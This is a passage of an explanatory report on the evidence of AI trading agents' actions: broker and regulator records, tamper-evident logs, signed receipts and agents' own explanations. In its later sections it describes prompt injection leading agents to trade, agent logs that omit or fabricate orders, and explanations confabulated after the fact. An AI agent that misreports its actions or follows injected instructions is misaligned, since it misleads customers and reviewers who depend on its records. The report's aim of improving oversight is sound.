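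Crypto.com tells customers who suspect a stolen key to check their transaction history after the stop. Its support staff handle missing trades, order discrepancies and problems with the kill switch, but not faults in OpenClaw itself. If a customer sent the stop command by chat and trading continued, support handles questions about when Crypto.com received the command. To find out whether OpenClaw sent it, the customer would need to check the logs on their own computer.

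As of December 1, 2026, Coinbase's documentation doesn't describe an activity log for agents. The error message for an order over the spend limit is evidence of the limit that applied at the time. But the message goes to the agent, so the customer may never see it unless the agent's program saves it.

Payments for research data leave a better record because Coinbase settles them on Base, a public blockchain, where anyone can look them up and neither the agent nor Coinbase can change them unnoticed. Coinbase also has the agent create a unique key for each payment and reuse it if the first attempt times out, so a retry doesn't create a second charge. A similar key on every order would show a reviewer whether the 10:02 purchase was a retry of the order the customer wanted or a new decision to buy.

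### What the law requires brokers to record

In the United States, SEC Rule 17a-3 requires brokers to record every customer order, including the account, the terms, any change or cancellation, and the times the broker received and entered it. If someone else entered the order for the customer, the broker must identify that person. If the customer entered it on an electronic system, the broker only has to note that. A broker will probably treat an agent's order as one the customer entered electronically. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, notes that Robinhood treats investment decisions made through an agent as the customer's own.

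Under Rule 17a-4, the broker has to keep these records for three years. It can store them in a form that nobody can overwrite, or in a system that logs every change and deletion and can recreate the original.

US regulators also have the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database that lets them follow an order for shares or listed options from one firm to the next. SEC Rule 613, adopted in 2012, requires brokers to report the customer's identifier, the terms of the order and the time of each step. For a cancellation, they must also report whether the customer or a broker gave the instruction. FINRA requires the computer clocks used for these reports to stay within 50 milliseconds of official US time.

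A regulator could use the CAT to reconstruct the four Ford purchases almost to the millisecond. It would find no record of the agent being disconnected at 10:06, because a disconnection isn't an order or a cancellation. Customers can't search the CAT themselves.

Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/565 requires investment firms in the EU to record a client's order as soon as they receive it. The record identifies the algorithm that made the investment decision only if that algorithm is within the firm. MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, also requires exchanges to have their members flag orders generated by algorithms. A retail customer's agent isn't part of the firm, so it probably gets no identifier. If the broker's own program decided where to send the agent's order, the order could still carry that program's identifier, and a careless reviewer might mistake the program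 for the agent.

EU exchanges keep their own order records, which distinguish a cancellation by the exchange from one by the member. The broker is the member, so the code would be the same whether a customer cancelled an order, an agent cancelled its own order or a kill switch cancelled every order.

The EU's 2017 clock standard required accuracy within 100 microseconds for high-frequency algorithms, one millisecond for most other electronic trading, and one second for trades negotiated by voice.

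| Record | Does it identify an AI agent? | Does it include the customer's revocation? |
|---|---|---|
| US broker's order record | Probably not; a note that the order was electronic is enough | No |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | No | No, only who cancelled an order |
| EU firm's order record | Only an algorithm within the firm | No |
| EU exchange's order record | Only an algorithm that the member reports | No, only whether the member or the exchange cancelled |

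India comes closer on the first question because the code on an order shows that it came through an API, though not which customer's agent sent it.

Brokers may keep revocation records for their own reasons. In the United States, an email from the broker confirming the disconnection would probably count as a business communication, which the broker must keep for three years. The customer also gets a copy, so the broker can't later revise this evidence alone.

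These rules also don't cover the AI provider or the customer's computer, so they set no standard for the clocks and logs of either. The EU AI Act will require automatic logging, but only for high-risk systems and, according to Zhao, not before December 2027. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not trading with one's own savings.

Good records wouldn't settle who is legally responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not whether somebody validly granted that authority or who is liable for the result. In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC whether a broker's obligations survive when a third-party AI places the trade. Finder had found no public answer when it wrote its summary.

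### Tamper-evident logs

A company can make its log harder to falsify by including in each entry a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. If someone changed the 10:04 entry from 300 shares to 30, the fingerprint in the next entry would no longer match, and they would have to redo every later entry to hide the change. The company can also sign each entry with a digital key so that outsiders can't add false ones.

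The company could still rewrite the whole chain and sign it again, so someone outside the company should hold a copy of a recent fingerprint. If the company sent one to an auditor at 10:10, the auditor could detect any later change to the 10:09 entry.

Chaining proves that nobody has changed the entries, but not that the log is complete. If the agent's program never recorded the 10:09 order, its log would have no broken fingerprint or invalid signature. Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint by Dai and colleagues, on a log kept by an agent's own software. The log had 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

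A reviewer can compare the agent's log with the broker's records, which a different party wrote, and look for orders missing from either one. If an order appears only in the broker's records, the agent might have failed to log it, or a thief might have used the credential. If an order appears only in the agent's log, it may never have reached the broker, or the agent may have made it up.

Comparing an agent's log with a server's log may not show who sent a message. In Zhao's email example, the agent's signed log lists three messages and the mail server's log lists four. The logs don't show whether the agent or a person sent the fourth, because people also use the agent's account and the server recorded only the account. A broker would have the same problem telling an agent's orders from the customer's if the agent traded under the customer's password.

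The broker's log is good evidence of what the agent ordered, because the agent can't edit it. It is weaker evidence in a dispute about the broker's own conduct, such as whether it accepted an order after the revocation, because the broker holds the records of both times and would lose money if they showed that it did. Outside records help only partly, since the market's records show when the order arrived there but not when the revocation happened. The customer's best evidence would be a confirmation email or a screenshot from 10:06.

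### Signed receipts

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service which receives an agent's request should sign a receipt for it. In the prototype, called Sello, a broker would do this in four steps:

1. It checks the agent's token, which contains the customer's public encryption key.
2. It carries out or refuses the request, and writes a receipt with the time, the type of action and the result.
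3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the customer can read it, and signs it with the broker's own key.
4. It posts the receipt to a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

The customer can later collect the receipts without help from the agent or the AI company, and neither of them can forge one. The public log adds its own time stamp, so if a broker wrote a receipt a week late and backdated it to 10:05, the two times would be a week apart. A short gap between them would prove little, because a service may post receipts in the background after answering the agent.

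A receipt contains only fingerprints of the request and the response. The customer therefore needs a copy of the original order to check that it was for 300 shares and not 30.

Receipts take little computing power to create. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, each one took about 0.45 milliseconds and was just under half a kilobyte. Creating one for each of the nearly 30 million agent transactions that Robinhood reports per day would take a single processor core less than four hours and produce about 14 gigabytes of data. The tests didn't include the time needed to send receipts to a public log.

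A bigger obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A broker would be signing evidence that customers could use against it, so it may wait until a regulator or a competitor forces it to take part.

A customer's receipts can also be incomplete. Whoever runs the public log could return only 10 of a customer's 20 receipts, and all 10 would pass every check. Posting receipts to several independent logs makes them harder to withhold. An agent that trades somewhere without receipts leaves none, so an empty list could mean either that the agent traded there or that it did nothing.

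Sello covers the agent's requests but not the customer's tap on the disconnect button. A broker could sign a similar receipt for the revocation, with the exact time and a list of the gateways that had applied it. In the Ford example, that receipt would be more useful to the customer than receipts for all five unwanted orders.

### The agent's own explanation

The customer can also ask the agent why it bought the extra shares, and will probably get a fluent answer. But the language model generates that answer from the text in its context, without a stored record of the computation that led to the order. If the first purchase is missing from that context, the answer can't identify the omission as the cause, and might instead give a reason such as Ford looking cheap at $12.00.

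Notes that the agent wrote before the order are somewhat better, because the customer's complaint can't have influenced them, but they are still the agent's own account. Figuera points out that if an agent is compromised or has a bug, the code that misbehaves also writes the log. After a prompt injection, the notes might omit the malicious web page or present its instructions as the customer's wishes.

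An agent's memory can also change after it places an order. Testers of Robinhood's in-app agent could ask it to display its memory file and correct it, so a reviewer who reads the file later may not see what it contained at the time of the order.

An approval that exists only in a chat is also weak evidence of what the customer agreed to. Zhao distinguishes between a confirmation that the agent's interface logs and a permission that a separate server grants for one exact action. If the agent's log says only "user confirmed", a reviewer can't tell whether the customer approved 100 shares and the agent ordered 300. An approval screen run by the broker provides stronger evidence if the broker stores the stock, quantity and price with the customer's answer. Neither record shows whether the customer read the details.

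The agent's explanation can still help a reviewer find evidence. If the agent mentions an article about Ford, the reviewer can search that article for hidden instructions. The saved web page and the tool calls are much better evidence than the agent's account of its own motives, but they may not last. In Robinhood's employee test, a contract required the AI company to delete prompts and tool responses from its systems on a set schedule. A customer who expects a dispute should export the chat and the agent's log soon after the stop, before clearing the conversation or uninstalling the program.
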